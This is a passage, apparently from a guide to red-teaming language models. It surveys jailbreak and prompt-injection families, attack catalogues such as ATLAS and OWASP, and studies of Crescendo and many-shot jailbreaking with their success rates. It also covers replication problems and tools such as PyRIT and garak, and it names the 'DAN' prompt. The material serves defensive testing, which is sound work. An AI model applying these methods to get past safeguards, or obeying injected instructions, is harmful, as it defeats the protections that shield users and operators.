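| Source | Dhahbi and Thimmaraju |

Disguising prompts in leet-speak made all three models slightly harder to attack. A tester who reads this entry can leave the technique for later. Without the entry, they might spend a day rediscovering that old leet-speak prompts don't work.

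Access to the working example is restricted because attackers also read about attacks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue from an American non-profit research organisation, has an entry for adversaries who search published research on the weaknesses of AI models. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju released all their prompts and code, arguing that other writers had already documented the patterns and that defenders would gain more than attackers. Full release is reasonable for leet speak, but it would be a poor rule for a new technique that gets weapon instructions out of a current model. A team can let every engineer in the company read the rest of an entry and give the working example only to the people who need it.

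Public catalogues cannot replace the team's own. An ATLAS entry gives a technique's name, permanent identifier, description, references, dates, the kinds of AI system it applies to, and a rating of how much evidence there is that attackers can use it. It has no fields for the models tested or for success rates, so the team can borrow the names and identifiers but has to supply its own results.

### The main families of technique

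Dhahbi and Thimmaraju adopt two explanations of why jailbreaks succeed from a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes the two aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many languages, codes and formats from its training text, but its safety training covers far fewer of them, so it may understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

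Role and framing attacks mostly exploit competing objectives. The attacker gives the model a character to play, or presents the request as fiction, research or police training. Models answer many legitimate requests of these kinds and have no way to check who is asking. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found that claiming to be preventing the crime in question worked better than the other cover stories on GPT-5 and Claude, while fiction worked slightly better on Gemini.

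Encoding and language attacks rely on mismatched generalisation. The attacker writes the request in a code, splits it into pieces for the model to reassemble, or translates it into a language that is rare in the safety training. A filter that looks for particular tokens (the fragments into which text is split before a model reads it) may miss the disguised words, because changing the spelling changes the tokens. In the Berlin researchers' test, simple tricks in English mostly failed against all three models. When a prompt arrived in pieces, Claude remarked on the splitting and refused. Euphemisms worked better than these tricks, roughly doubling the scores of GPT-5 and Claude, perhaps because a polite paraphrase doesn't look like a disguise.

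Gradual escalation spreads the attack over a conversation. It begins with a harmless question, and each later message asks for slightly more, often by referring to what the model has just written. A safeguard that checks one message at a time misses the attack because no single message warrants blocking. The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it is continuing, so the next small step looks consistent with what came before.

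Long-context attacks exploit models' tendency to continue patterns in their prompts. If a prompt contains a great many examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions, the model becomes more likely to answer another one, and enough examples can outweigh its refusal training. Models that accept longer prompts leave room for more examples. MITRE also points out that a malicious instruction stays active for longer when the model can retain more of a thread. In a shared workplace channel, one person's message could affect the answers everybody else receives.

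Optimised strings come from a computer search. Someone with access to a model's weights can calculate how changing each token would alter the probability of a chosen reply. Software can then adjust a string step by step until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has started to agree tends to carry on, since a refusal would be an odd continuation. These strings exploit patterns in the weights that human testers would not think to look for, and strings found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one. The strings may be gibberish, which a filter for unnatural text can catch, but other search methods produce readable prompts.

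Prompt injections, introduced earlier, hide instructions in data and work because a model can't reliably tell the two apart. ATLAS lists many techniques that exploit this weakness. An injection may ask the assistant to save a false "preference" in its memory, so that the effect outlasts the chat. It may tell the model to wait for the user's next message before acting, which can defeat a safeguard that disables tools only while the model reads untrusted text. An attacker may also put instructions in a tool's description, which an agent often sees in full while the user sees a shortened version.

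Some attacks don't need a prompt. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or find and remove the part of its internal activity that produces refusals. MITRE classifies these methods as jailbreaks. They matter to a company that sells access to a closed model only if somebody steals the weights, so a catalogue should list them separately from attacks that any customer could try.

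### Arranging entries by stage, risk or goal

ATLAS arranges techniques by the stage of the attack, following ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer attacks. The July 2026 release has 16 stages, called tactics, from reconnaissance, when an attacker gathers information, to impact, when the damage happens. A technique can serve more than one tactic. For instance, an attacker may use a jailbreak to get around safeguards or to gain the use of a tool.

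The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. It had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and an archived copy of the May 2026 file has 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Much of the new material concerns AI agents. Entries come from research, incidents and outside contributors. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen organisations for their help with the latest phase, including banks, security companies and a hospital group.

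A catalogue arranged by stage suits attacks with several steps. Researchers at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without constant supervision. They matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence as a diagram, which let them look for chokepoints, the techniques on which many attacks depend. A red team could use such a diagram to decide what to test first.

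ATLAS, however, covers all jailbreaks in a single entry, whose description lists nine common prompting strategies, including role-play, escalation, encodings and rigid output formats. By contrast, the poisoning of an agent's tools has a main entry and three sub-entries. A team that tests chatbots would need to add its own subdivisions, because nearly all its work would fall under the jailbreak entry.

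OWASP, the software-security foundation, starts from risks to an application. The OWASP GenAI Security Project published its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* on 3 August 2026. SC Media reported that the risks are, in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Excessive agency means that a system has more power to act than it needs, and embeddings are the numerical form in which many systems store documents for searching. A separate top ten for agents dates from December 2025 and begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal, according to notes hosted by CIRCL, a computer-security response centre in Luxembourg.

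The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on hundreds of experts for its 2026 list and, for the first time, checked their ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said that the ranking matched the incident records most clearly on excessive agency. The match was much weaker for prompt injection, which kept first place although few recorded incidents involved it. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that the list's writers call this a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer become incidents. This may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice injections or if attackers had easier methods. A red team shouldn't drop a technique because of a low incident count, or treat first place on the list as a measure of how often the attack happens.

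Ten headings are easy to remember, and they give engineers and managers a common vocabulary. They are less useful to someone planning an attack, because they mix methods (prompt injection), results (misinformation) and programming faults (improper output handling). The list is best used to check that an operation has not ignored a whole area of risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) from the research literature. The report sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and what the attacker controls. For generative AI, the four goals are making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and misusing the system for purposes its owner forbids. An attacker may control some training data, the model itself, a resource the model will read, or only the questions put to the model.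 The taxonomy covers classes of attack and has no numbered inventory of techniques. It fits a threat model well, because a team that has already chosen its actor and impact can go straight to the relevant classes. However, it puts role-play and leet speak in the same class, because an attacker using either has the same goal and access.

### Learning from attackers and their conversations

To find finer distinctions, researchers have studied what attackers do. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models, some for a living and others out of curiosity. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what interviewees say instead of starting with a list. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in groups such as rhetoric, fiction and the manipulation of language.

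Interviews can show why someone tried an approach and what they did when it failed, which a saved prompt doesn't record. They also capture skills that testers learned through practice and never wrote down. But people describe only what they remember and can put into words. The study first circulated in 2023, so it offers little on agents that browse the web and send email.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by Jiang, Rao and colleagues, describes tricks found in logs of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used a language model to identify the tricks that users had tried, and grouped similar ones into about 5,700 clusters. They then had models combine several tricks at a time to disguise plain harmful requests, and built a set of 262,000 training examples from the results. This method finds tricks that no expert would mention in an interview. However, it can find only what people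 typed into the services whose logs the researchers had, and a skilled attacker might well avoid a service that publishes its logs.

Jailbreak prompts make up one entry in ATLAS, most of the 35 techniques in the interview study, and 5,700 clusters in the conversation logs. These catalogues differ mainly in how finely they divide attacks, so the size of a catalogue is a poor guide to how much it covers. A person can learn 35 techniques, but thousands of clusters are better suited to software that generates attacks automatically, with the clusters grouped under a smaller set of headings for human readers.

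### Sorting techniques by the defence they test

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju of the Technical University of Berlin sort techniques by the defence each is meant to get past. Their Four-Checkpoint Framework, published in 2026, classifies defences by whether they work on the input or the output, and by whether they react to literal features, such as forbidden words, or to intent. This gives four checkpoints, and each of the 13 techniques targets one.

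The researchers reviewed 1,879 harmful requests from four public collections and picked 81 that were clearly different. They sent each request to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first in plain form and then in its disguised forms, each time as a single message with no follow-up. Three requests to reproduce copyrighted text got only the literal disguises, because a cover story makes little sense for them. That left 1,104 tests for each model and 3,312 in all.

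Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. The researchers divided each grade by three to get a weight, so an answer that gave most of the requested information counted as two-thirds of a success. The average weight, called the weighted attack success rate, was 52.7%, while only 22.6% of answers were fully compliant. Most of the gap came from grade 2 answers, which made up about 42% of the total.

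| Defence the technique targets | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Literal check on the input | Leet speak | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent check on the input | Research as a cover story | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Literal check on the output | Answer requested as pseudocode | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent check on the output | Question turned into one about detection | 82% | 80% | 78% |

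Defenders can learn from comparing the second and third rows. These models rarely complied when a request used disguised words, but they often complied at least partly when it came with a respectable cover story. GPT-5 complied fully in only 7% of the cover-story cases and Claude in 3%, so a test that counted only full compliance would have missed most of these failures.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also conclude that output defences are the weakest, but their experiment can't establish this. The prompts aimed at the output also carried a cover story, so they combined two attacks where the others used one. The researchers acknowledge this, and they describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, since refusal training affects the whole model and has no fixed place in a sequence. Their results for Claude also suggest that a checkpoint isn't a single defence. Of the three techniques aimed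 at the literal output check, one scored 24% and another 74%. The scores should have been closer if all three techniques were testing the same defence.

The scores for detection questions are even harder to interpret. The researchers turned a request for help with identity theft into a question about how a monitoring system would spot it, and a bank's fraud department would need a good answer to that question. The judge knew the category of harm but did not see the original request, so some of the 82 to 87% that these questions scored may be legitimate help that it counted as a leak. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded its own answers, and it came out as the safest of the three models. The researchers compared 100 of its grades with their own and found 91% agreement, which limits the likely error but does not remove the conflict of interest.

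Sorting by defence is still a good idea for an internal catalogue. A company's own red team can check its logs to see which filter blocked a prompt and which let it through, so it doesn't have to infer the defence from the model's answers.

### One finding in three catalogues

The email assistant from the discussion of scoping is a good test case. An instruction hidden in a message led it to send private emails to an outsider.

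| Catalogue | Where the finding belongs |
|---|---|
| ATLAS, July 2026 | Five entries: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; LLM Prompt Obfuscation; LLM Prompt Injection (Indirect); Data from AI Services (AI Agent Tools); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| OWASP, 2026 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| Four-Checkpoint Framework, 2026 | No suitable place |

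A manager who counted failures by category would count the same event as five failures, three or none, depending on the catalogue. ATLAS splits the attack into steps, any of which the company might block. OWASP uses three headings to separate the method, the damage and the design fault that allowed the attack. The easier repair is to limit whom the assistant can email, which falls under OWASP's "excessive agency" heading.

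The Four-Checkpoint Framework has no category for the finding because it deals with users who ask for harmful content. It does have a specific technique for disguising a request for fraud instructions as a question about detection, which ATLAS covers only under its general jailbreak entry.

The catalogues also define terms differently. OWASP files jailbreaking under prompt injection, while MITRE's July file gives the two separate entries. But MITRE defines direct prompt injection so broadly that it includes a user typing a prompt to get harmful content, so two careful people could file the same jailbreak under different entries.

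No public catalogue is likely to suit every red team. A team can give each technique its own permanent number, link it to the matching entries in public catalogues, and note which edition of each it used. The 2026 OWASP list makes this easier because it includes references to ATLAS, NIST's work and CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The team can then describe each finding using Microsoft's threat-model scheme, with the technique field referring to the team's own catalogue.

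### Keeping the catalogue current

Duplicates build up because different people discover the same trick and give it different names. A maintainer can merge two entries, keeping both examples, if they exploit the same weakness through the same kind of access. ATLAS still has some overlap, since encoded text appears in both the jailbreak and prompt obfuscation entries. But its maintainers also reorganise entries. In May 2026 "Publish Poisoned Datasets" was a separate technique. On 31 July they created "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts", with datasets, models and agent tools below it, and it appears to have absorbed the older entries.

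They also wrote notes on where one technique ends and the next begins. A case belongs under the poisoning of tool data if an attacker plants false material in a database and a legitimate tool retrieves it, and under tool poisoning if the tool itself is malicious. Such notes take a few minutes to write and prevent duplicate entries.

Frequent revision introduces errors. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the ATLAS team has moved to monthly releases and has a filter that sorts techniques by maturity. The levels are feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (shown in a realistic test) and realized (used in a real attack). The July file rates deepfake-assisted phishing as feasible, the lowest level, although the same entry refers to a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup 25 million dollars. Somebody has to read the entry to notice that this rating is wrong. Software could catch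 another error, in the entry on stolen login cookies, which gives the wrong technique number in a cross-reference.

Catalogues that borrow from one another also diverge. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April version of ATT&CK split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". ATLAS still had the old tactic in July. A company that uses both would therefore see its totals change for reasons unrelated to attacks, unless it records which edition of each it used.

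Techniques that no longer work need a status that takes them out of routine testing without deleting them, because they may be needed again. Version 20 of ATT&CK, for example, restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, according to MITRE's October release notes, *Updates* (2026). Results from three models make leet speak a candidate for retirement, but it may still work on a smaller model with weaker safety training, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju did not test it in combination with a cover story. A team can mark such a technique as dormant, try a handful of examples on each new model, and bring it back if any succeed. If the team merges one entry into another, the old number should lead to the new one so that people can still follow references in past reports.

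The number of prompts a team sends can overstate its coverage. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent 1,104 prompts to a model, but all were single text messages. They note that they left out longer conversations, images and sound, attempts to extract or manipulate the system prompt, and attacks that retrain the model. A grid shows such gaps better than a total number of prompts. The rows are techniques and the columns are the places where an attacker can reach the product, such as the chat box, uploaded files, retrieved web pages and tool descriptions. Each square holds the date and result of the last test, or the reason for not testing. For a customer-service bot that reads attachments, an empty square under uploaded files would be more worrying than a few missing variants of role-play.

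Even a full grid covers only known techniques, just as the keyword lists that Ren and colleagues heard about covered only known words. The team should therefore add any new technique that succeeds in the untargeted part of an operation to the catalogue.

The catalogue can also make tests misleading, because developers want to train their models and classifiers on its examples. After this training, the attack success rate falls, but the model may have learned only to recognise those examples. Holding back some prompts for a final test does not solve this if the developers have trained on others that use the same technique. Holding back whole techniques, preferably from several families, and not sharing them with the developers is safer. If the success rate drops sharply for the techniques used in training but hardly changes for the rest, the safeguards work only against the techniques they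 were trained on, and the underlying weaknesses remain.

A model trained only on attacks can also learn to refuse anything that resembles one, including a novelist's question about poison or an analyst's question about phishing. The WildTeaming training set therefore includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A catalogue entry for a framing technique could likewise include a few legitimate requests in the same form, so that the team notices when a fix has made the product less useful to its intended users.

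## Turning published write-ups into tests

Many entries in a red team's catalogue start as a paper, post or report by someone outside the team. Such a write-up can save weeks of searching, but the reported success rate depends on the models, requests and judges used, and may be very different on the team's own system. Two techniques that became public on 2 April 2024 show what can happen between first publication and routine use.

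### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a gradual escalation technique from Microsoft. The attacker sends a series of harmless-looking messages that rarely name the forbidden goal.

They examined the mechanism with a mild goal, getting Meta's Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two harmless questions about the history of swearing, the model's probability of agreeing was 99.9%. Leaving out the first question cut it to 17.3%. When the final request named the word instead of using "it", the probability fell below 1%. The model was apparently reacting to what it had already written.

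The researchers then automated the attack with a program in which GPT-4 conducts the conversation. Whenever the target refuses a question, the program deletes that question and tries another. They ran it ten times on each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against GPT-4, 56% of attempts succeeded, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. GPT-4 also judged the answers. A second judge checked its reasoning, because the first sometimes found that an answer completed the task but didn't mark it as a success. Both judged whether an answer completed the task, not whether its instructions would work.

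Before submitting the paper, Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their employer, Microsoft, and gave them three months to respond. They supplied example conversations and their program for automating the attack. No company asked for more time, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters. They also released the program publicly in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool. By 26 April, Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company, had included Crescendo in its monthly threat digest.

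Microsoft described its defences in a blog post that month, according to SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Its filters had been checking one message at a time. Giving them the whole conversation, with no other improvements, made Crescendo much less effective. Microsoft also added a separate detection model, which the conversation can't influence as easily as it influences the chatbot.

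Crescendo has since become a standard test of defences. For *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers used PyRIT to run it 20 times on each of ten goals against a Llama model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. In earlier tests, a range of single-message attacks had succeeded against this defence only 3.8% of the time on average, but Crescendo got past it. The verdicts of PyRIT's model judge didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so they checked by carrying out five of the attacks by hand.

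Papers on newer attacks often use Crescendo as a baseline, which gives some idea of how it performs on later models. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns and retries. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) and *CoFiBreak* (2026) each compare Crescendo with a new method.

| Target model | Crescendo's success rate | Requests | Source |
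|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% of attempts; 98% of requests within ten attempts | 50 from AdvBench | Russinovich and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 159 from HarmBench, another public collection | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 25% | The same 159 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | The same 159 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | The same 159 | Zhang and colleagues |
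| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 12 tasks | *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 12 tasks | *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% in one attempt; 41% within ten | HarmBench | *CoFiBreak* |

Only Zhang and colleagues' four rows are directly comparable. They suggest that OpenAI made progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and that a recent model can still be very vulnerable. Against Claude Opus 4.6, 11% of requests succeeded with one attempt and 41% with ten, so a single attempt isn't enough. If every request had the same 11% chance of success, about 68% would succeed within ten attempts. The lower actual figure suggests that some requests succeed much more easily than others, so a team should look at which ones succeed as well as how many.

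A multi-turn attack doesn't always need its later turns. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and three of the four successful jailbreaks came in the first round. The attacking model also refused to write three of the attacks meant for Gemini, which made Gemini look safer than it was. Resistance to one multi-turn method doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a jailbreak rate close to zero against the multi-turn attacks in *Automating Deception* (2025), but Crescendo, a different multi-turn attack, succeeded against it on a third of the Echo Chamber tasks.

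### Many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023 the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), most of whose authors were at Anthropic, studied how attackers could use the extra room. The attack puts up to 256 invented examples of a compliant assistant before the real request. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On a separate set of questions about malevolent personality traits, around 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all the models tested, including GPT-4.

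The effect followed a simple formula. If n is the number of examples and P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, then on average:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α is how quickly it learns from the examples, and K is a floor. The same kind of formula describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, so a defence that stopped this learning altogether might damage a useful ability.

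The formula also shows why retraining was a disappointing defence. Training the model to refuse many-shot prompts raised C but hardly changed α. If K were zero and α were 0.5, for example, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples to reach the same probability. This helps if the product only accepts short prompts. Otherwise, the attacker can write a longer prompt, or combine the technique with another jailbreak to reduce the number of examples needed.

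Changing the prompt worked better. With 205 examples, warnings placed before and after the attacker's text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings would affect ordinary use.

Anthropic told other developers and academic researchers about the technique in confidence before publishing, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper. It reasoned that the attack was simple enough for others to discover soon. The team withheld the model that had written its examples, a version without safety training.

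Russinovich and colleagues ran into this gap when they compared many-shot jailbreaking with Crescendo, their own technique. They found no published code for many-shot jailbreaking, and the public model that the paper suggested for writing examples produced none that worked. They borrowed examples from another project and used 100 of them, because 128 strained their access to GPT-4. Their reconstruction succeeded in 37% of attempts and Crescendo in 56%, but the difference may partly reflect how well they rebuilt the rival attack.

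Early on, a separate group within Anil's team used its own code to repeat the many-shot attack on HarmBench, where the attack outperformed the other jailbreaks on Claude 2.0. Later work has concentrated on defences. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to estimate how a model would respond to more examples than it has room for. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour, which requires no retraining.

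There is less evidence about how this attack works on recent models than there is for Crescendo. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried a version with 20 examples on the small open model Qwen3-8B, and it succeeded on one request in 50. That is weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes another attack that uses long prompts. It surrounds a harmful request with pages of harmless text on the same subject, so a filter that looks for long runs of forbidden questions would miss it. A red team should test both kinds of prompt at the greatest length its product accepts.

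### What each kind of write-up offers

Both techniques appeared in an academic paper and a company post, and the two formats were useful for different things. Red teams also use three other kinds of source.

- **Academic papers** usually explain the mechanism best, because researchers remove one part of an attack at a time to see what matters. They also choose their own judge and the rival attacks for comparison, and have an interest in a high success rate.
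- **Company security posts** are better on repairs. Microsoft's post gave no success rate for Crescendo, but any developer could copy the idea of filtering whole conversations. Its *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* likewise recommends safeguards outside the model.
- **System cards**, which developers publish alongside new models, describe the harms they tested for and the results. They seldom contain enough detail to repeat an attack, but a team can reuse the categories and sometimes the requests.
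- **Bounty disclosures** come from outsiders whom a company pays for finding flaws, as Microsoft does for Copilot. They concern a real product with all its surrounding software. A report of one success doesn't say how many attempts failed.
- **Forum archives** contain the prompts that amateurs pass around, so they show what a product will face on its first day. Most are old. The best-known, "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), failed on every OpenAI model in the Echo Chamber tests but still worked on a quarter of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

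Well-known attack techniques eventually appear in public scorecards too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced a safety index on 1 December that, among other things, tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it can help a company choose a model but can't replace testing the finished product.

### Why results shrink on replication

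One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic. Its example appeared to show the model starting to explain how to make a bomb, but the published answer was cut short. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing that would help anyone build a bomb.

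Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 forbidden requests. Their StrongREJECT score gives a refusal zero and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the answer is. Most of the jailbreaks scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. The main exceptions used one language model to rewrite prompts for another. But an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would still have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models.

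Part of the explanation is that many earlier researchers had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The jailbreaks also seemed to make the models less capable. To test this, Souly and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse, and on a model without safety training, which refused nothing. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

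Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem with translation in October 2026. Across three small open models, attacks in rarely used languages were counted as successful 96% of the time when the test only looked for words of refusal, but 2.7% of the time when a model graded the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of 50 answers they checked by hand, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

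In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than in the original papers, with individual attacks ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. Fang and colleagues deliberately kept each paper's own definition of success, and they matched its model and requests where they could. They also gave a second round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen more than ten points short, which raised the average. Their results show that most of these figures can be reproduced, but Souly and colleagues' results show that a reproducible figure may still measure the wrong thing.

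Red teams should be careful about assuming that jailbroken answers will be poor. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The strongest known attack on Anthropic's classifiers caused almost no loss. A technique that produced nonsense in 2024 may therefore produce a competent answer from a newer model.

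### Adopting a technique

A red team can turn a write-up into a test in six steps.

1. **Extract the mechanism.** State in a sentence which weakness the attack exploits, and list what it needs. Crescendo needs a product that remembers the conversation, and many-shot jailbreaking needs one that accepts long prompts. If the product offers neither, the team can record that and move on.
2. **Rebuild it on a harmless goal.** For example, testers can tell a model never to mention pineapples and see whether the attack makes it do so. This reveals mistakes in the code without producing anything dangerous. It doesn't predict success on a real target, because refusal training may be much stronger than one instruction.
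3. **Reproduce the reported result.** The team should use the same model, requests, number of attempts and judge as the write-up, or an open model from the same study if the developer has withdrawn the original. It should also send the plain requests just as often. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful questions 100 times with no jailbreak, and for half of them it gave at least one answer that their stricter judge counted as harmful.
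4. **Vary it.** Testers change one thing at a time, such as the subject, the language or the number of turns. Anil and colleagues learned in this way that their examples didn't have to match the final request, provided they covered a wide range of subjects. If only the original wording works, the team has found a prompt and not a technique.
5. **Test it on the team's own system.** The goals should now come from the operation's threat model, and the product's usual safeguards should be on. Failures of the attacking software need a separate count, or they will look like good defences.
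6. **File it.** Besides the usual fields, the catalogue entry notes every way in which the team's version differs from the published one.

The third step often takes the longest, because papers leave out details such as when to retry and how to format a request. Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks that their agents built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For the most complicated attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. If a paper has no code, a poor result may therefore mean only that the team built the attack badly.

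Fang and colleagues' agents averaged 28 minutes per attack, which makes it practical to adopt many techniques rather than only a few well-known ones. Using a variety matters because the 30 attacks' success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. The researchers warn that a paper or its code could contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents, so a team that automates this work should treat every write-up as untrusted.

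### Manual and gradient-based attacks

Academic researchers have put a lot of effort into gradient-based attacks, which use a model's weights to compute optimised strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that red teams should usually start with simpler techniques, which in their operations often worked as well and sometimes better. For example, one model that refused written requests for illegal content often complied when testers put the same instructions in a picture.

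Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of the gap between research and real attacks. The study examined 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing detector and found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that gradient-based attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which commercial products don't give. Handwritten jailbreaks also spread much more widely on forums than computed strings do.

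This is good evidence of what attackers do, but weaker evidence of which method works best. Criminals have no reason to use complicated methods while stretching a logo is enough, and they may change their methods once it stops working. Microsoft based its comparison on its own experience, not on a controlled experiment.

Controlled tests partly support the claim. Souly and colleagues found that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Under Nguyen and colleagues' stricter scoring, persuasion succeeded in 53% of cases and GCG in 27%, although persuasion was allowed five attempts per request and GCG only one. But language models, not people, wrote the persuasive prompts and the most successful attacks in Souly and colleagues' tests. Generating prompts this way doesn't require access to the target model's weights, so a team can automate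 its attacks without computing gradients.

Gradient-based attacks are still worth studying. Anyone can run them on an open model, and the strings they produce sometimes transfer to closed ones. They also test a new defence more severely, because a defence that stops every prompt people have thought of may still fail against a computed one. Access to a model's internal probabilities also helps with measurement. Anil and colleagues could see a harmful answer becoming more likely long before the model gave it, while a tester reading only the answers would have seen only refusals.

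For a chatbot or email assistant built on someone else's model, simple attacks on the whole product are a better use of a small budget than gradient-based attacks. A developer about to release a model's weights, or one that relies on a single classifier to keep weapon instructions from the public, should pay for both.

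## Running attacks with software and AI attackers

Once a red team has a working version of a technique, most of the remaining work is trying it on every goal, in several forms, several times over, and again whenever the product changes. Software does this repetitive work well. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's team turned to automation because it had too many products, with too many kinds of risk, to test entirely by hand. Other programs use AI models to look for attacks that nobody has written down yet.

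### From catalogue to program

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024, and by early December 2026 it had reached version 1.2.1. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, it includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual attacks, and a framework for building custom tests. NVIDIA's garak, now at version 0.18.0, is a scanner with more than 190 ready-made tests, called probes. Both tools are free and have similar parts under different names.

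| Part | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Datasets | Included in each probe |
| Transformations of a prompt | Converters | Buffs |
| Attack routines | Attacks, packaged as named techniques | Probes |
| System under test | Targets | Generators |
| Judge | Scorers | Detectors and evaluators |
| Stored record | A database of conversations and scores | A full report of each run and a "hit log" of successful attacks |

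PyRIT keeps the goal separate from the technique, much as an attack catalogue does. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* explains that a technique bundles an attack routine with its settings, its opening messages and any instructions for an attacking model. Each technique has a name and tags, so a tester can select role-play alone or every single-turn technique. The goals come from a dataset when the test runs.

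A converter changes a prompt before the attack routine sends it, for example by translating the text, encoding it or putting it into a Word document. Testers can chain several converters. A single-turn routine sends one message, sometimes with a prepared conversation in front of it. In a multi-turn routine, an attacking model reads each reply and writes the next message.

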